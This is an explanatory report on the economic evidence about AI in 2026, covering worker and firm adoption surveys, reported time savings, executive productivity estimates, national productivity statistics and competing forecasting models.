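Few employers run an experiment like PSG's or time every chat, as Alibaba did, so the main evidence for the rest of the economy comes from surveys. US workers report time savings that add up to about 2% of all working hours, while executives think AI has raised their firms' productivity by only about 0.3% in three years. Surveys also differ widely on how many people and firms use AI at all.

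### Why adoption figures differ

The share of workers who report using AI depends mostly on the period the survey question covers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports whether people had ever used AI for any of 11 tasks at work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts workers who use it at least once a month. *Does generative AI save time at work?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis) gives the share who used generative AI for work in the past week. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers both occasional and daily use.

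| Use of AI at work | Share of US workers | Survey, all 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever, for any of 11 tasks | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau, March |
| At least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, third quarter |
| At least once a month | 45% | Lazer and colleagues, summer |
| In the past week | 39% | The FRED Blog, second quarter |
| Daily | 16% | Gallup, third quarter |

The Census survey's rates of weekly and daily AI use are close to those in the other rows. Of the 55% of workers who had ever used AI at work, 30% had not used it in the past week and 24% had used it every day. This means about 39% of all workers had used it in the past week and 13% had used it every day.

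Daily use is growing faster than occasional use. In *AI Use at Work Rises*, Kemp reports that a year earlier, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. The 53% includes both people who ask a chatbot a question every few months and developers who run agents all day.

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used it, and 78% of those in the United States. The gap is wider over the same period, since the Census Bureau's figure was only 18% when that survey ran, from November 2025 to January 2026.

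The two surveys use different questions. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm uses AI in any of its business functions. Until November 2025 it asked only about "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that used AI only for its accounts could answer no. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list to tick, which included text generation, machine learning for data processing, robots and autonomous vehicles. A list may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Only 41% of firms ticked text generation, and another 28% counted as AI users without ticking it.

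Large firms use AI more than small ones, but most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the Census Bureau's 18% rises to 32% if each firm is weighted by its number of employees. Suppose nine firms have ten employees each, one has 410, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but that firm employs 82% of all workers. If half of its staff use AI, 41% of all workers do.

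A survey of workers can find far more AI users than a survey of firms. In November 2025, about 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Some probably did so without their employer's involvement, and a manager who had bought no AI tools could reasonably have answered that the firm didn't use AI. Firm size still can't explain the whole gap between 32% and 78%. The list of technologies probably accounts for much of the rest, and executives who agree to join a research panel may also run more modern firms.

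### What nearly 6,000 executives say

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions through existing business surveys run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The US and British surveys recruit people by telephone and don't pay them, which reduces the risk that respondents are impostors. In these surveys, executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment have matched the later results well.

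The executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among them, 28% don't use it at all, 41% use it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours.

About nine in ten survey respondents reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, and the average effect on employment was close to zero.

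Executives expect AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7% on average. American executives predict the largest rise in productivity, at 2.3%, while British executives predict the largest fall in employment, at 1.4%. About two-thirds of the British fall would come from hiring fewer people.

The forecast gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, but the calculation can't capture very large effects. Respondents chose from five bands, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every expected gain above 5% as 7.5%. If the 12% of firms in that band gained 20% on average, the forecast for all firms would double to about 2.9%.

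Employees expect AI to raise productivity by 0.9%, less than executives expect, and to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives expect job losses, and their forecast deserves more weight because they decide how many people to hire. However, neither group can know how many jobs new firms will create.

*Firm Data on AI* also reports plans to repeat the survey twice a year from 2026. Only Britain had an earlier round, in February to April 2025. By the following winter, British executives' own use of AI had risen from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Their forecast for productivity growth had risen from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the fall in employment they expected had grown from 0.8% to 1.4%. All these answers predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

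### From hours saved to a gain for the workforce

The FRED Blog's figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In the second quarter of 2026, the reported savings equaled 2.2% of all working hours, including those of people who don't use AI.

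Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who work 40 hours a week, and its staff use AI as much as the average US workforce.

1. About 392 employees use AI during the week.

2. Each of them saves about 2.25 hours, or 5.6% of the working week.

3. Together they save 882 hours. The whole firm works 40,000 hours, so the saving is 2.2%.

4. If they spend three-quarters of the saved time on other work, the firm gains about 660 hours of work, or 1.7%.

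5. If half of that extra work is held up at a later step, such as a manager's approval, output rises by about 0.8%.

The fractions in the last two steps are assumptions, but the first three steps reduce a saving of 5.6% per user to 2.2% for the firm. Someone who reads that AI saves its users more than two hours a week could easily expect a much larger effect on the economy.

The 2.2% is also a cumulative total, and workers were already saving 1.6% of their hours by late 2024. Savings therefore grew by only 0.6 percentage points in about a year and a half. Even if every saved hour produced as much as an ordinary hour of work, this would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

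The estimate of time saved per user agrees with the Census Bureau's. Of the workers who had used AI in the past week, 25% said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% said they had saved no time, and 3% said they had needed extra time. If those who saved more than four hours saved an average of eight, the average for all users was about 2.3 hours, and that group accounted for just over half of the total time saved.

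In Lazer and colleagues' survey of about 20,000 workers, the 9% who said they saved at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. The national total therefore depends heavily on a few people's guesses. If those 9% saved half as much as they reported, the total would fall by more than a quarter. The survey also used a non-random online panel, which may have included too many keen users of technology.

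### The Danish study

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, including accountants, teachers, software developers and customer support staff. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, so they could measure whether AI had changed workers' pay without relying on the workers' own reports.

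About 43% of these workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had employers who banned it. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Firms with more enthusiastic staff may be more likely to take these steps, so the difference doesn't show how much training would increase use elsewhere.

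In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3%. Among users, 85% said they spent saved time on other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Users could give more than one answer, and the percentages are shares of users, so they don't show how much of the saved time went to work.

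Chatbots also created entirely new tasks for about 8% of users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbot use, and for roughly 17% of those whose employers encouraged it. Some of these tasks produce something new, such as marketing copy drafted with AI. Others exist only because people use AI. Legal staff wrote rules for its use, and many teachers had to detect homework written by chatbots. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work of this kind. A chatbot can therefore save a student time while adding to a teacher's work, which a survey of users' time savings would miss.

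Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using difference-in-differences. Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours, and the data rule out average effects above 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large time savings. According to the research summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

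Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer people or cut more jobs than other workplaces. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as it has in the United States, but it fell no faster at firms that encouraged chatbots. This is evidence that chatbots did not cause the decline, at least up to 2024.

Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often to IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People often change jobs for higher pay, with or without AI, so chatbots may have contributed little to this difference.

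The study is strong evidence about pay but weaker evidence about productivity. If chatbots raised output by 3% and workers received half the gain, pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too small for the study to rule out. Employers could also keep the whole gain or pass it to customers through lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard revised the study in March 2026, but its records end in December 2024, before most firms began to use AI agents.

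### How much work do people delegate?

AI companies can study conversations instead of relying on users' memories. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into augmentation and automation. In augmentation, the user works with Claude, for example by revising a text together or asking for feedback. In automation, the user delegates the task.

Anthropic (2026) reports that 52% of conversations on Claude's website and app in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation was slightly ahead in the previous report. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land. Automation is more common when companies connect their own software to Claude, because a program can send thousands of requests without anyone reading each reply. Automation's share of this traffic fell sharply in February, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how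 workflows were classified.

The 45% figure is a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure how much of their work people delegate, or even how much of the work they do with AI. A conversation may be about anything from a single email to a week-long project. A user may also ask for a finished report, which counts as automation, and then spend an hour rewriting it in another program.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. One in five said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. But few people said AI did most or all of a task. The share was highest for software design, at 10% of those who do such work, and below 7% for every other task.

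Workers used only 6% of AI results without changes and about another 60% with minor changes. Even the unchanged results may have been supervised, since someone may have read them carefully and found nothing to correct. Similarly, only 6% of small-business workers who use AI said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of small business workers use AI most to boost productivity*.

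Anthropic's staff delegate far more work to AI. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees also produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. However, an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of human work, especially when some of the output goes unread. Few other firms have as much access to the technology or as much reason to use it.

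Delegating work to AI agents will make surveys of working hours harder to interpret. The FRED Blog reports that people use generative AI during 6.3% of their working hours. If someone spends five minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works alone for three hours, the survey may count only the five minutes.

### Why executives see less than workers report

In late 2025, US workers reported that AI saved roughly 2% of all work hours, several times the productivity gain that executives reported. Some of these savings may not be real. Software developers in a METR study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Workers in Epoch AI's survey said about one in six tasks they did with AI now took longer.

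A correct estimate of time saved can still exaggerate the benefit. An employee who uses AI to make a presentation in one hour instead of five can truthfully report saving four hours. But if, without AI, the employee would have sent a short email that served the purpose, the firm has lost most of an hour.

Even when workers do save time, the firm's output may not rise. Among the small-business workers who use AI, 59% said they used the saved time to do more or better work, 28% to avoid overtime and 23% for breaks or personal tasks. Avoiding unpaid overtime benefits the employee but doesn't change sales per employee. Some employers do seem to turn the saved time into more work. Where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expects more of them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

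Executives may also fail to notice gains. They don't see every draft that an employee finishes early, and a firm's sales can rise or fall by several percent for other reasons. An executive who suspects that AI has added half a percent in three years may choose "no impact". If the 89% who reported no effect on productivity had in fact gained 1% on average, the gain for all firms would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%.

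Profits are easier to measure but even less directly related to time savings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. That is much higher than the share of executives in *Firm Data on AI* who reported an effect on productivity, perhaps because McKinsey surveys more large companies. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of organisations used AI, so most organisations that use it probably see no effect on profit.

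AI can save workers time without raising their company's profit. Suppose a company pays 400 employees a total of $40 million a year, and AI saves 2.2% of their hours. The saved time is worth $880,000 in wages, but the company still pays those wages. If AI subscriptions cost $30 per employee a month, profit falls by $144,000 a year until the company sells more, pays for fewer hours or cuts another cost.

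## AI in national productivity statistics

US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown about 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS considers the data too limited to credit AI with the rise.

### How statisticians calculate productivity

Labour productivity is an index of real output divided by an index of hours worked (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026). Real output is the value of goods and services, adjusted for price changes. Hours worked include those of business owners and unpaid family workers. If output grows 3% in a year and hours grow 1%, labour productivity grows about 2%.

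For total factor productivity (TFP), statisticians start with output growth and subtract the growth of labour and of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, each weighted by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

If output grows 3%, hours worked grow 1% and capital grows 4%, and workers receive 60% of income, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8%. Labour productivity grows 2%, and the other 1.2 points come from capital deepening, an increase in capital per hour worked. A country that fills data centres with chips can therefore raise its labour productivity without any increase in TFP.

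### Why AI's effect can be hard to see

The US national accounts have no line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. Highfill and Samuels work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. They find in their main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

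A gain in a small part of the economy barely changes the national figure, and preparing to use a valuable technology can lower measured productivity at first. For example, a firm of 100 people might assign five of them to spend a year organising its records and rewriting its procedures for AI agents. If output falls 5% while hours stay the same, measured productivity also falls 5%. The firm has built something valuable, but statisticians generally don't count reorganisation as investment. If output then rises to 10% above its original level, measured productivity rises almost 16% from its low point, which exaggerates the gain. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

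Productivity statistics can also miss improvements in quality. If a software company adds a useful AI feature and raises its price from $100 to $110, the extra $10 may reflect better software. If statisticians treat the increase as inflation, measured real output doesn't change. US software prices have risen recently, and Federal Reserve economists think new AI features may be part of the reason.

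Finally, early productivity figures get revised. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports that the bureau later lowered this figure to 1.8%, after cutting its estimate of output growth from 2.6% to 1.5%. The estimate of productivity growth for the whole year fell from 2.8% to 2.5%, and this 0.3-point revision is larger than some forecasts of AI's annual effect.

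The newest figures may move the other way. On 5 November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Later that month, the government raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Productivity rose a more ordinary 2.1% over four quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

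### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

A new data centre adds to GDP even if nobody who uses it becomes more productive. US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software grew at 9.6%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that spending on this equipment, software and data centres contributed 1.39 points of the 2.1% growth in GDP over the year to September, according to the news digest 财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026). But much of the equipment is imported. When a company imports $10 billion of chips, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, so GDP doesn't change. If the company also pays $2 billion for American construction work, GDP rises by $2 billion. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth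 Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that imports of chips and similar goods held back growth in the third quarter. If Jefferies did not subtract imports, its estimate overstates how much this spending added to American production.

The boom also takes resources from other projects. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, partly because builders can't find enough workers. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, making new equipment more expensive for other businesses.

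### The Federal Reserve paper

In November 2026, four economists at the US Federal Reserve published a review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI's effects on overall productivity appear small so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find small and mixed effects on employment, although AI may have affected some young workers and a few narrow occupations.

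Workers' reports fit this conclusion, since the time savings they describe could have added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. AI could therefore explain at most about a third of the 1.1-point rise from 1.3% to 2.4%.

The timing argument has a weakness, because whatever started the pickup may have faded since and AI may have taken its place. Carollo and colleagues also did most of their analysis in June, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They consider large and lasting productivity gains likely and think most of the transition is still to come.

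Unlike the Federal Reserve paper, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI is already having a material effect on official US productivity figures. It attributes half of the growth it examines to software and software research. But much of that software has little to do with generative AI, the main subject of the Federal Reserve paper. The two papers may therefore disagree less about chatbots and agents than their conclusions suggest.

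### Fast growth in a few industries

The best evidence for an early effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth from 2010 to 2026 averaged 7.68% a year in the sector and 1.22% overall.

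The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of real output. Its growth was 6 percentage points above its average, which would add about 0.4 points to national growth. National growth was 0.95 points above its average, so the sector could account for a little under half of the difference.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley found a similar concentration in November. It divided the economy into 64 industries and classified 12 as highly exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or assist with much of their work. Cailian Press (财联社) reports that these 12 contributed 2.0 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in output per worker over the year to the second quarter, and the other 52 contributed 0.4. A year earlier, the 12 had contributed 1.4 points and the other 52 had contributed 1.0.

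Output per worker grew 6.8% in the highly exposed industries and 0.8% in those with medium exposure, but fell 0.7% in those with low exposure. Dividing 2.0 by 6.8 suggests that the 12 highly exposed industries make up about 29% of the economy, so their share of the growth was almost three times their share of the economy.

### Did AI cause the growth?

An industry can grow because it sells AI or because it uses AI. A cloud company that rents out twice as many chips with the same staff has doubled its output per worker, even if its customers gain nothing. Morgan Stanley attributes the acceleration since late 2024 mainly to output connected with the construction boom and to capital deepening, rather than to companies across the economy reorganising their work around AI.

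Data from individual industries support this interpretation. Legal services should be among the first to benefit from AI, since lawyers work mostly with text, but the industry added staff while its output stagnated. Computer manufacturers hired faster while their output fell. Data processing and software companies cut jobs while their output grew quickly, which is what one would expect if AI were replacing staff. *AI是引擎还是杀手* (智通财经, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley thinks this probably happened but regards such replacement as a distant, secondary cause of productivity growth.

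In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (2026), Çakır Melek and Miller of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City compared industries by the share of their firms that use AI, with data through mid-2025. An industry where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points faster. However, differences in AI use accounted for only 19% of the variation in growth between industries, and firms in fast-growing industries may simply have more money to spend on AI.

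AI use explained even less of the variation in industries' contributions to the national pickup, under 3%. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers use AI. The four industries that contributed most after 2022 had also led in the 2010s, before ChatGPT. Some were evidently already good at raising productivity, so AI can't account for all of their recent growth.

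### Stanford's 12 indicators

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 national statistics for signs of an AI-driven transformation. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of one, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Total factor productivity growth was in the first group, with no break from recent levels.

The lab defines transformation as explosive growth, in which machines replace labour so well that adding more machines is enough to keep the economy growing. The test is therefore too demanding to detect an ordinary gain. AI could add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth for a decade, which would be a major achievement, without moving most of these indicators.

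The strong evidence is also less impressive than it sounds. Capital's share of income, one of the two indicators, would approach 100% in an explosive economy, but it has been rising for decades, so the latest increase could be part of that trend. Quartz (2026) reports that workers' share of output fell to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment, one of the mild signs, has only recovered to its level in the early 2000s.

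### How one formula gives two very different forecasts

Economists can also estimate the effect from the bottom up. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used this formula to forecast gains over ten years, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it with different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts.

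| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy affected, which for Acemoglu is 20% × 23% = 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the saving on the total cost of an affected task, which is 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%. Acemoglu's estimated productivity gain over a decade is the product of these two results, 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 30% and 22.8%, so they expect a gain of 6.8% over a decade, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

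The tenfold difference is the product of smaller differences in three inputs. Aghion and Bunel's share of exposed tasks is three times Acemoglu's, their profitable share is 2.2 times his, and their saving is 1.5 times his. Errors in the inputs also multiply, so a forecaster who is moderately optimistic about every input ends up with a very optimistic forecast.

The MIT Stone Center added three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in 2026, with gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. The smallest of these gains matches Acemoglu's estimate for a decade. BMO, a Canadian bank, cites the Congressional Budget Office's assumption that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points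 in early 2026.

### Which inputs has 2026 changed?

Acemoglu's estimate that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI now looks too low. In 2024, models mostly answered questions in a chat window, but they now operate office software, write tax programs and complete some freelance projects from start to finish. Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 60% is harder to defend. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, so almost all of the 60% would have to be desk work.

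The share of tasks that are profitable to automate has probably risen as well. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the $72 that Claude Opus 4.8 cost per task on OSWorld 2.0 would fall to $8 in two years, if developers passed the whole improvement on to customers. A task that isn't worth automating at $72 may be worth automating at $8. Slow adoption limits the productivity gains, however, since most American firms still don't use AI.

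Evidence on the average time saved by using AI is mixed. Support workers with an AI assistant saved about 13% of their time, half of Acemoglu's figure of 27%. In METR's pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed 45% less time than people with an older model, but the task suited AI unusually well. Savings on selected tasks have exceeded 27%, but nobody has found an average that high after counting the time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's work.

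Labour's share matters least. Changing it from 53.5% to 57% raises the forecast by only 7%.

If the exposed share and the profitable share were both 40%, and Acemoglu's other two inputs stayed the same, the gain would be 2.3% over ten years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. That is three and a half times his forecast and a third of Aghion and Bunel's. It would still be hard to detect in statistics that change by 0.3 points in a routine revision.

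The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. If AI also speeds up research or leads to new products, as Bontadini and colleagues expect, the gains could be much larger than the formula gives for any plausible inputs.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until about a decade later. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees AI in the same position. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity, but note that economies have taken a long time to absorb past revolutionary technologies. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that this will change in five to eight years. Messer runs an AI company and so has a stake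 in the forecast.

If AI's productivity gains are merely delayed, they should spread from companies that sell AI to those that use it, such as law firms, banks and hospitals. Firms that reorganised first should pull ahead of similar firms that started later. TFP growth should rise even after the data centre boom slows, because the gains would come from better methods and not just more equipment. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth and found that the weakest ones, which make up about 64% of the economy, together contributed nothing. That percentage is a useful baseline because it should shrink as the gains spread.

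Alternatively, tasks AI can't do may keep limiting the gains. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $50 spent on tasks AI can do and $50 on tasks that need people. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the total falls to $55, a saving of 45%. Another tenfold improvement lowers the total to $50.50, a saving of only 8%. The product will still cost at least $50 until AI can do some of the remaining work. Slow code review has already limited software firms' gains in this way.

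If this limit persists, new models should keep breaking benchmark records while productivity growth rises for a few years and then falls back. More of each firm's spending should go to the people who do the remaining tasks, so workers' share of income should stop falling or even recover. That share was at a record low in 2026, but this is only weak evidence against a lasting limit because the decline began long before generative AI and has other causes.

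Small effects in 2026 fit both explanations, and both could be partly right. The limit also changes as models improve. In the example, if AI can do all but $10 of the work, the minimum cost falls from $50 to $10. A small technical advance can therefore have a large economic effect if it automates the last task delaying the rest. The history of computers is a poor guide to when that might happen, because computers could not do the work of the people reorganising firms around them.
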